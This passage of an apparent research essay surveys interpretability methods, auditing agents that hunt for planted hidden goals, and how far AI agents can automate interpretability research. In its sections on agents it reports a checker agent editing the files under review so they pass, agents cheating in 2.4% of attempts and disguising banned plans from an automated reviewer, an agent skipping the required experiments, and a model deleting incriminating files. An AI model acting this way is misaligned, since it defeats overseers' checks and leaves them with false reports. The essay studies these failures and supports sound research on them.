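The descriptions gave researchers a clue for fixing a bug during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. The researchers guessed that some training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found such data when they looked.

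But the verbalizer's descriptions also contain false claims. A description may correctly identify a text's subject as Korean historical records but name a source that the text never mentions. False claims about the text stayed about equally common throughout training. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more when it recurs over several tokens. Claims about what the model "believes" can't be checked as directly as claims about the text, though the researchers did find that signs that the model recognized a test became rarer when they made test scenarios more realistic.

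Anthropic classifies the verbalizer as a non-mechanistic technique. It produces a readable guess at what an activation contains but does not show how the network computed that activation.

### Sparse circuits

OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, published in November 2025, aims to provide that missing explanation. Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to follow.

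The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit in the network that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another detects whether a mark is single or double. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

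A circuit for counting nested brackets provides a harder test of understanding. The researchers found that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Someone who had only seen the model succeed on short lists would have had little reason to expect this failure.

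*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind this work, compares it with earlier circuits. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. The new method can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while OpenAI's built new models to be easier to explain. A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the new models' nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

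Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method cannot fully interpret frontier models or produce interpretable models that are equally capable. They suggest building interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and looking for patterns that recur in larger models. They have also connected sparse models to existing ordinary ones, so that changing an interpretable part of the sparse model produces a matching change in the ordinary one. So far they have shown this for two simple tasks.

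The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple, and working out each circuit by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. Other small networks have been harder to interpret. In January 2026, a post that links to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* introduced AlgZoo, which the post's title describes as "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters". All the weights of such a model would fit on a few sheets of paper, but a person can see every number and still not understand what they do together.

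### Sceptics, and the 2027 target

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott called the ambitious goal a "misguided quest" in the title of a May 2025 commentary, which *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites.

In his August 2025 essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts answers several sceptical views. One is that faithful explanations must grow more complex as systems do, until the explanations are useless. He replies that people built neural networks and can study them as closed, deterministic systems, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that a short explanation exists. Gao and colleagues themselves allow that capable models may do complex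 tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

Potts argues that interpretability findings have led to better models. In 2013, for example, researchers developed a method for seeing which parts of an image a network relied on, and used it to build a record-setting image classifier. Later, the discovery of a copying mechanism in language models led to better designs for another type of network. Both uses made AI more capable, but Potts concedes that safety is a harder case and wrote that he still had no success story there. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internal circuits to do so.

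The Sonnet 4.5 audit came out the following month. It partly answers him, since interpretability researchers helped assess a real model, though their method required little understanding of the model. The Mythos monitoring is a better answer, because the researchers used autoencoder features to find problems in training and sometimes fixed them.

Anthropic's own target is much higher. In 2025, Amodei set the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The tools in the company's 2026 reports detect some problems, but the autoencoder missed the grader that the verbalizer picked up, and the verbalizer invents details. Meeting the target would take a large improvement in reliability. "Most" is also difficult to measure, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers can count successes when they plant the flaws themselves, but planted flaws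 may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Anthropic also warns in the Mythos report that, without further progress, its current alignment methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

### How long the lags have been

In the table below, a finding counts as part of a safety assessment once a developer has used it as evidence about a model it was preparing to release. The last two columns give the earliest known dates, and empty cells mark unknown values.

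| Finding | Began as open-ended work | First published | First use on a production model | First part in a safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition in toy models | Yes | September 2022 | 2024, through sparse autoencoders | September 2025, through sparse autoencoders |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Yes | 2022–2023 | 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet | September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
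| Steering vectors from paired texts | | | | September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attribution graphs, which trace circuits for one prompt | Yes | 2025 | 2025 | February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Persona vectors, which represent character traits | | July 2025 | | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Natural language autoencoders | | May 2026 | By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 |
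| Sparse circuits | Yes | November 2025 | | |

Sparse autoencoders took two to three years to go from first publication to use in a safety assessment. Attribution graphs took about a year. Natural language autoencoders were in use about three months before Anthropic published them. All three were much faster than the seven years Mansfield measured for industrial products, and somewhat faster than his quickest industry.

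The table makes the lags seem to be getting shorter, but it would do so even if they weren't, because a method published in 2025 can appear in the last column only if somebody used it within about a year. Any slower methods from 2025, such as sparse circuits, have not reached use yet. Research on the internals of large language models is also too young for anyone to have observed a ten-year lag. Measuring from publication also leaves out the time spent on a method before the paper comes out. Anthropic's researchers, for example, were already struggling with superposition in 2021.

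Like Mansfield's products, nearly all of these findings are successes, so they are weak evidence about a new finding's chances. The findings that were used quickly also required only partial understanding. Anthropic could subtract a "testing" vector without knowing how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests, and could flag a suspicious transcript without knowing what most of the active features did. Google DeepMind describes the field's practical successes as the result of "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". One to three years is therefore a reasonable guess for the lag before a new tool becomes useful, if it gives researchers a better but still incomplete view of a model. Nobody has produced a full account of a frontier model, so this estimate can't be extended to how long one would take to become useful.

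## How much interpretability research can AI systems do now?

People did most of the research behind those lags. AI systems can now do a good part of the routine work, such as finding a feature for a named concept, explaining the parts of a small circuit, and writing and debugging experiments. They are much less reliable at noticing when an experiment contradicts their conclusion. In the most demanding test so far, they couldn't take an open-ended project to a publishable result.

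The newer systems are mostly *agents*, language models that repeatedly run code or other tools, read the results and decide what to do next. The work they might take over divides roughly into six jobs: labelling features, finding circuits, testing a given hypothesis, auditing a model for a hidden flaw, choosing questions, and inventing new concepts. Researchers have measured how well AI systems do the first four much better than the last two, because success in those four is easier to define in advance.

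Automation began with labelling, when Bills and colleagues (2023) had a language model read the texts that activated a neuron and describe what they had in common. The same year, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with a program called ACDC, which cuts connections inside a network and keeps those that matter for a chosen behaviour. People still decided which experiments to run. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, credit Rott Shaham and colleagues with building an agent in 2024 that designed its own experiments.

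### Finding and labelling features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the labelling task by giving an agent the label and asking it to find the feature. For example, an agent might receive the concept "Portuguese" and have to search 131,072 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a fairly small Google model. The agent writes short texts, sees which features each text activates, and then submits one feature. The researchers tested ten agents on 20 such tasks and compared their choices with features that human experts had picked.

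The agents were nearly as good as the experts at choosing features that responded to the concept but not to similar texts. On a scale where 100 means perfect separation, the best agent scored 93 and the experts scored 99.

The agents did much worse at steering. A language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept came through in Gemma's writing, and the researchers counted only the improvement over both ordinary output and output steered in a random direction. The experts' features added about 2.3 points and the best agent's about 1.3. The test's design probably explains part of this gap. The agents could not try steering with a feature before submitting it, while some of the expert features came from public steering presets.

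The individual searches show both good and bad scientific habits. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a cat feature, it found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tested it on phrases like "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The feature responded to those too, so it was only detecting the letters, and Opus 5 rejected it. But when the same model was looking for a Portuguese feature, it submitted one that had scored higher on an English text (4.50) than on a Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a clinical symptoms feature, submitted one that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and described that response as negligible.

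In both failures, the agent designed a good test and then misread the result. Tan and colleagues found that this happened frequently. Searching more widely didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score after testing about 32 candidate features per task, and Opus 5 scored almost the same after testing about 80. The agents' scores followed the general ability of the underlying models quite closely (a rank correlation of 0.8), so future models will probably do better at these tasks even if nobody trains them for it.

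### Finding and explaining circuits

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an agent produce 20 pieces of interpretability research. Half replicated published work, and half answered open-ended questions, such as which circuits process sarcasm. The researchers then reran the code to check these projects and ten written by humans.

Some of the agent's circuits did not do what it claimed. In one replication, it studied a well-known circuit for finishing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent concluded that the evidence strongly supported its circuit, but the circuit on its own scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, which means it leaned slightly towards the wrong name. In an open-ended project on how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the agent's circuit did only 0.73 times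 as much damage as removing random parts of the network.

Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as missing statistical tests. These figures sound worse than they are, because a project counted as failing if it missed a single checklist item in any of three automated checks. They also combine the agent's work with the human projects, so they don't show that agents are worse than people. It is more worrying that about 23% of the projects drew conclusions without enough justification.

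The checker, itself an agent, found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they had missed. In early runs, however, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to.

Agents can help explain a circuit once somebody has located it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They used 84 small networks that other researchers had each trained to follow a known program, so they knew the correct explanations. For each part of a circuit, the agent observed its activity, proposed a role for it and ran an experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refuted the proposal, the agent tried again, with a limit of three attempts in total.

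The best of four language models sorted 79% of the parts correctly into five broad categories, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common category. The model that best described what the whole circuit did was right for 83% of the networks. Detailed descriptions of the parts were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

The agents struggled mostly with testing their hypotheses. The stronger models' first hypotheses nearly always fitted what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran successfully 93% of the time, but its experiments tested its claims less well.

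Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without imposing these steps. It ran intervention experiments on only 15 of them, and for four it guessed the answer from examples without loading the network. It still described the overall task correctly as often as the more careful agent. So an agent can score well on final answers without doing the work that would make them trustworthy.

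The agents were also tested on a ten-part circuit that helps Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model, add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight parts correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro had given the best explanations on the small networks, but it did worse on this circuit, explaining one part correctly and getting seven wrong. It often treated a signal that merely correlated with the answer as a cause of the answer.

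Ordinary models have no known correct explanation to check an agent's work against, so Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations with human analyses of six published circuits. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, came fairly close to the human analyses. But a simpler system, in which the model received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, did about as well.

Part of the reason may be that the model already knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the components and their roles from memory. They then tested how much the system relied on evidence by replacing each experimental result with

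(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result.

Accuracy hardly changed at lower values of α, but fell substantially once α passed about 0.7. If Claude had worked purely from memory, its accuracy would not have fallen, so it must have used the results to some extent. Accuracy may have changed so little under heavy noise because Claude could still pick out the pattern, or because it filled in the gaps from memory.

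The human answer key had problems too. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the published label would have lost marks, even though its description may have been better.

### Auditing a model for a hidden flaw

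Auditing tests avoid this difficulty because the testers plant the flaw and know what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such test, in which human teams looked for the flaw.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to agents that could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These results come from one model with one hidden goal, and the agents used 2025 models.

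Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a broader benchmark, AuditBench, from 56 models with planted behaviours such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties. Asking the models about these behaviours does not reveal them. The auditing agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Models trained on invented documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, and further training to resist discovery made auditing harder.

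Interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that only examined what the model said and did. Similarly, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports no clear gains from giving interpretability agents activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Automated auditing could therefore make AI safer without advancing interpretability much, because an agent can find a flaw by questioning a model thousands of times and still not explain how the model produces it.

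### Research with a score to improve

The strongest results come from alignment research in which agents could measure their own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested them on small models in training runs of about 30 minutes.

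The researchers scored a method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8, where the maximum is 1, achieves half the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks. It is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

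On all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Some of the agents' methods for resisting jailbreaks applied a 2024 finding by interpretability researchers, editing the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal.

Chen and colleagues collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, but the conditions favoured the agents. Each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and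 suggest that agents could supply promising methods for people to refine.

Giving an agent a researcher's idea to start from did not improve its performance, at least on problems where the benchmarks already defined success.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A few tried to disguise a banned plan from the automated reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

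They also ran an early study on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, and raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 could differ considerably in other ways.

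### Choosing questions and inventing concepts

Agents did far worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

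Both questions were close to interpretability. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. The agent looked for signals of this inside the model.

The agents completed all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, and the only technical problem they couldn't solve themselves was a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

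The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the main problem. The agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak experiments and then committed to whatever was left. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six measures of the model's internal activity, found none that worked, and concluded that nothing inside the model would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

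Criticism didn't help much either. The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer about fifteen times, and it never accepted one. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it mixed fatal flaws with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

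Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result probably isn't a quirk of one system. Both companies have since released stronger models, which might not fail as badly.

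AI companies make stronger claims about research automation, but these are hard for outsiders to check. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page safety report for GPT-5.6 doesn't mention it.

Some systems attempt the whole process of interpretability research. *Mechanist* (2026) describes agents that generate hypotheses from a research goal, test them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, check the results, and record unexplored directions for later rounds. A person still supplies the goal. The paper's four case studies are too few to estimate how often the agents fail.

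There is hardly any direct evidence on whether AI systems can invent a concept as useful as superposition. The closest measurement is from Chen and colleagues, whose agents mostly stayed close to the literature. On the problem of flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on a single approach. When the researchers accepted only ideas that a language model rated as novel, the agents produced more unusual methods, which that model rated as more novel than the human ideas. One of the resulting methods did much better in a behavioural audit than the agents' usual approach, and the other did worse. But these were new ways of training a model to meet a fixed target, which is a much smaller advance than a new idea about what networks are doing.

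### Is interpretability easier to automate than other AI research?

Interpretability research suits AI agents in some ways. The agent has complete access to the model it is studying, and many experiments only require running an existing model, whereas someone developing a training method has to train a model to test each idea. Haklay and colleagues' agent needed an average of 14 tool calls to analyse one part of a circuit.

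*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ranks mechanistic interpretability second among ten areas of safety work. Only scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are hard for people to check, ranks higher. The post gives interpretability 5 out of 5 for the quality of its feedback, because researchers can steer a model and see whether its output changes. Its author calls the ranking rough and doubts that AI systems will easily come up with new methods.

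A score of five out of five seems too generous. Steering shows whether a feature has an effect, but the reason can remain unclear, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files. Measures can also disagree. In the search for Portuguese features, several agents submitted features that had no effect on Gemma's writing.

Agents can improve almost any score researchers give them, but in interpretability it is often unclear how useful a better score is. Agents could presumably have raised the standard score for sparse autoencoders faster than Google DeepMind's team did, but they would have learned just as little from doing so.

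Wrong explanations are also unusually hard to notice. If an agent proposes a bad training method, the resulting model will usually do badly on some test, but a false account of a circuit doesn't make the model work worse and may sound as convincing as the true one. Gemini's seven mistaken descriptions of the arithmetic circuit would have been difficult to spot if people had not already worked out what the circuit's parts did.

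*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast took about a week and is meant to be taken lightly, but its reasoning fits what researchers have measured so far. Interpretability probably falls between the two kinds of research. Much of it is engineering, which agents now do well, but the field hasn't agreed on what makes an explanation good. If researchers agree on that for some class of problems, agents could take over much of the search for explanations.

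A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks such comparisons between fields matter little. In the commenter's view, current models already have enough technical knowledge but lack a general ability to do exploratory research, so all the fields will be automated at about the same time, once models acquire that ability. The failures Kirgis and colleagues observed were roughly of this kind. The post's author replies that models will learn some research skills before others, so fields whose work is easier to check will still be automated first. The measurements so far support the author's view, since agents already come close to experts at separating one concept from another but still give up on a good hypothesis after a few hours.

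## Could automation shorten the wait enough?

The shortest AI timelines are short largely because forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research. If they do, the same systems should also be able to help people understand neural networks. The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim made this argument in mid-2025 in *StefanHex's Shortform*, his running notes on LessWrong. He wrote that automation would fit decades of research into months or years, and that interpretability should benefit about as much as other AI research, or perhaps more because it depends less on hardware. Capabilities and interpretability would then speed up by a similar factor, so the prospect of automation arriving soon would not be a reason to put less effort into fundamental interpretability, contrary to what he had heard people say.

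Heimersheim was defending new fundamental ideas, such as new toy models and new ways of splitting a network into parts, rather than bigger versions of existing sparse autoencoders. He did not rule out that interpretability might be too hard for other reasons, and he agreed that some other safety work becomes more important when timelines are short.

### What an equal speed-up changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI capabilities are five years of human-paced research away from a dangerous level, and that interpretability is 15 years away from being able to deal with it. At human speed, interpretability would be ready ten years too late. If both kinds of research become ten times faster after the first year, capabilities reach the dangerous level after 1.4 years and interpretability is ready after 2.4.

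The gap has shrunk from ten years to one, but interpretability still comes second, and that one year contains as much capability progress as the original ten. If interpretability had needed only four years of human-paced work, it would have finished first at either speed.

So an equal speed-up doesn't rescue interpretability. But if a short timeline comes from automation, the date alone is a poor reason to give up on slow research. The two sides should argue instead about how much human-paced work each field has left. Interpretability very probably has more left if the goal is a full account of a frontier model, but it may not if the goal is a tool that catches some kinds of deception.

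The cancellation fails if timelines are short for a reason other than automation. There may be so little capability work left that human researchers will finish it next year with modest help. Interpretability would then get no period of fast research before the danger arrived. Heimersheim limits his argument to timelines that automation has shortened, but nobody planning a project today knows which kind of short timeline they face.

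Automation would also come too late if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes a good researcher. A system may be able to break into computers or mislead its users well before it can run a research programme. This is already true to some extent. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking ability, at a time when agents still couldn't get an open-ended project past expert reviewers.

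The speed-ups may not be equal either. If the rough forecast is right that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, interpretability would be further behind than Heimersheim expects. If interpretability became only five times faster in the example above, it would arrive after 3.8 years, more than two years after the danger. But the forecast supports Heimersheim on hardware, because it assumes that interpretability depends much less on computing power than does work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model.

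### A model of the wait

Suppose interpretability has *L* years of human-paced work left before it reaches some goal. People do the work alone until year *A*, when AI systems start to do much of it. From then on, a share *h* of the remaining work goes no faster than before, and the rest goes *s* times faster. The goal arrives in year

*A* + (*L* − *A*)(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If *L* = 15, *A* = 1 and *s* = 10, again only as an illustration, 14 years of work remain after the first year. If AI can speed up all of it, that work takes 1.4 years, and the goal arrives after 2.4 years. If AI can't speed up a fifth of it, that fifth takes 2.8 years and the rest takes 1.12, so the goal arrives after 4.9 years.

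This table gives the arrival time in years for other values of *s* and *h*, keeping *L* = 15 and *A* = 1.

| Speed-up factor *s* | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 8.1 |

When AI makes the work only twice as fast, the speed-up factor matters most. Once *s* reaches ten or so, *h* dominates. With *h* at 0.2, making the AI researchers another ten times faster saves only one year. Halving *h* to 0.1 saves 1.3 years without any improvement in the AI researchers. However fast they become, research as a whole can never go more than 1/*h* times faster, which is five times when *h* is 0.2. (Computer engineers know this relation as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.)

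Estimates of *A* vary a lot, partly because automation comes in degrees. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, by which he means an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the same date at a bit below 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. Interpretability research can speed up before full automation. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reportedly told someone at Redwood Research that the trainees he supervises are already much faster with AI assistance, though this account is second-hand and doesn't include a number.

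The period of fast research could also be brief. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. He thinks AI that beats all humans at their jobs will probably follow within a year. With *s* = 10 and *h* = 0.2, about 3.6 years of human-paced interpretability work would fit into that year. For 20 years to fit, as Heimersheim's "decades" would require, *h* would have to be below 5% even if the AI researchers were infinitely fast.

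The model leaves out a lot. It treats *L* as known, although nobody can say how many years of work the field needs to reach an idea it hasn't had yet. It also assumes that *h* is constant, but more capable AI systems would presumably take over some of the work that once needed people. Even so, it shows that anyone who expects automation to make interpretability pay off in time needs a view about *h* as well as about how capable the AI will be.

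### What AI labour may not speed up

Some of *h* is time spent waiting for computers. Suppose a ten-week project spends eight weeks on thinking and programming and two on training runs. A tenfold speed-up in labour cuts the eight weeks to less than one, but the training runs still take two weeks without more chips. Waiting should be a small share of *h* for the many interpretability experiments that only run an existing model. It is a larger share for methods that train new models, especially OpenAI's sparse models, which take a lot of compute to train.

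Insight also takes time when each idea depends on the one before. For example, researchers needed the idea of superposition before they had a good reason to try sparse autoencoders. A thousand agents working for one day provide nearly three years of labour, but they have only a day to build on each other's results. Mis-Understandings, a commenter on LessWrong, worries that the number of AI researchers will grow faster than the speed of each one. In that case, automation would greatly speed up work that can be done in parallel, such as labelling millions of features, but would do much less for a long chain of dependent ideas.

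Interpretability does avoid the slowest step in some other sciences, which is waiting for data, because researchers can rerun a model whenever they like. Another commenter, avturchin, points out that much ageing research consists of collecting data on people as they get older. No amount of AI labour can make them age faster, so collecting the data now is clearly useful even if AI later does all the analysis.

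People also have to choose what the AI researchers work on and check their results. These two jobs could easily become most of *h*, because more AI labour creates more of both. Ten times as many projects means ten times as many decisions about which to continue, unless people let the AI systems decide.

The prospect of automation affects which work is worth doing now. A year's worth of work done today brings the goal forward by a full year if AI could not have sped it up, but by only about five weeks if AI could have done it ten times faster. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of work is which.

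### Handing over unfinished work

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that research could be valuable even if the people who start it have no hope of finishing it, because AIs could later continue it. People can direct a capable AI to a problem only if somebody has already understood the problem well enough to describe it. Without a range of partly developed research directions, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov therefore thinks it can be important to make as much partial progress as possible before AI-driven research takes off, including on problems that would take people decades to solve.

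The argument doesn't depend on long timelines being likely. It would hold even if automation were certain to arrive in two years, as long as the automated researchers could do useful work before anything went badly wrong.

Nesov mainly had in mind agent foundations, the theoretical study of how ideal agents would reason and make decisions. He contrasted it with interpretability of language models, which he thought was more likely to be useful soon. But ambitious interpretability is much like agent foundations in that its main payoff is distant. When Heimersheim made his cancellation argument two months later, Nesov replied that it was basically the argument he had already made.

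But he added that only the AI systems would get the decades of extra research time. People would struggle to understand the AI systems' discoveries and would depend heavily on AI advice about what they meant. If people had already worked out their research priorities, they might be able to keep the AI systems on the right problems. This is probably the best argument for unfinished work, because such work helps people supervise the research even if the AI systems don't need the help.

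It is unclear whether the AI systems will need early human work. A lack of ideas wasn't the main obstacle for the agents studied by Chen and colleagues or by Kirgis and colleagues. Someone replying to Heimersheim suggests that future AI systems might very quickly reinvent everything people have done, so early human work would give them hardly any head start.

Early work is more likely to help if the first breakthrough is by far the hardest, as Heimersheim believes. Nobody can write a conventional program that speaks fluent English, or explain how even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, does it. He expects the first language model to be much harder to understand than the second, just as understanding one alien mind would help with the next. He also expects methods that don't start from human concepts to keep working as models grow, because they rely on mathematical patterns in the network. But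 he can't be sure those patterns will last, and automated researchers may do best with approaches that people would never have thought of.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, thinks a flawed research direction might become entrenched if thousands of AI researchers inherit it. He would rather give them less but better guidance, perhaps about how to do research and verify it. The worry is serious for interpretability because a large AI workforce that started from today's sparse autoencoders could produce millions of feature descriptions without checking whether features are the right things to describe.

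### Who the AI researchers will work for

An unfinished research agenda is useful only if someone tells AI agents to finish it. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, points out that either the leaders of AI companies or AI systems they defer to will make this decision. If company leaders don't respect a research direction, their agents probably won't pursue it, and the earlier work will probably be wasted. He concludes that researchers with long-term projects should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how the work would help.

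Jurkovic expects a period in which agents are very good at doing research but still poor at managing it. Companies would then want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and would tend to hire people they already knew and trusted. He also suggests postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easier. He admits that some of this advice conflicts, because a large engineering project can be a good way for a researcher to build credibility.

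John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disagrees with Jurkovic about who will choose what automated researchers work on. He argues that no company stays far ahead for long, and that companies sell access to models close to their best. As long as at least one keeps doing so, outside researchers can direct AI systems at whatever they like. He therefore thinks they should learn to use these systems well for research, and needn't spend time persuading company leaders.

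Lucas Teixeira objects that the companies still control most of the computing power. Once AI can automate research, he expects them to use more of it for their own research and sell less to the public, so outsiders won't be able to keep up. He thinks research speed matters only relative to the speed of capabilities progress, because finishing a project sooner won't help an outside team if a catastrophic AI is finished before it.

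Wentworth doubts that computing power will limit safety research at all. He also sees good economic reasons for companies to continue selling their models, since building a model and finding uses for it take different skills. At least five companies had plenty of computing power when he wrote, and he thinks it unlikely that all of them would keep their models to themselves.

Thane Ruthenis describes how they might all do so anyway. Past a certain level of ability, a model might be so useful for cyberattacks that releasing it would bring lawsuits and political pressure. Or it might run a business so well that its developer would earn more by using it than by selling it. Companies might also sell access only to large, vetted customers who could pay very high prices. And if progress accelerates, a 90-day lag could leave a model as far behind the best one as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. He wants safety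 researchers to arrange early access before this happens.

Events since then support parts of both views. Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview, much as Ruthenis had suggested a company might. Outside researchers have used very strong models as agents to find features, but those agents studied a small model that anyone can download. Outsiders would usually need a frontier model's weights to study its internals, and most leading companies don't release them. Wentworth's reply deals well with access to AIs that can do research, but not with access to the model they would study.

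Jurkovic is therefore probably right about the case that matters most for open-ended interpretability. A company's leaders will decide whether thousands of agents examine its newest model, and they have an obvious commercial reason to give the agents other work.

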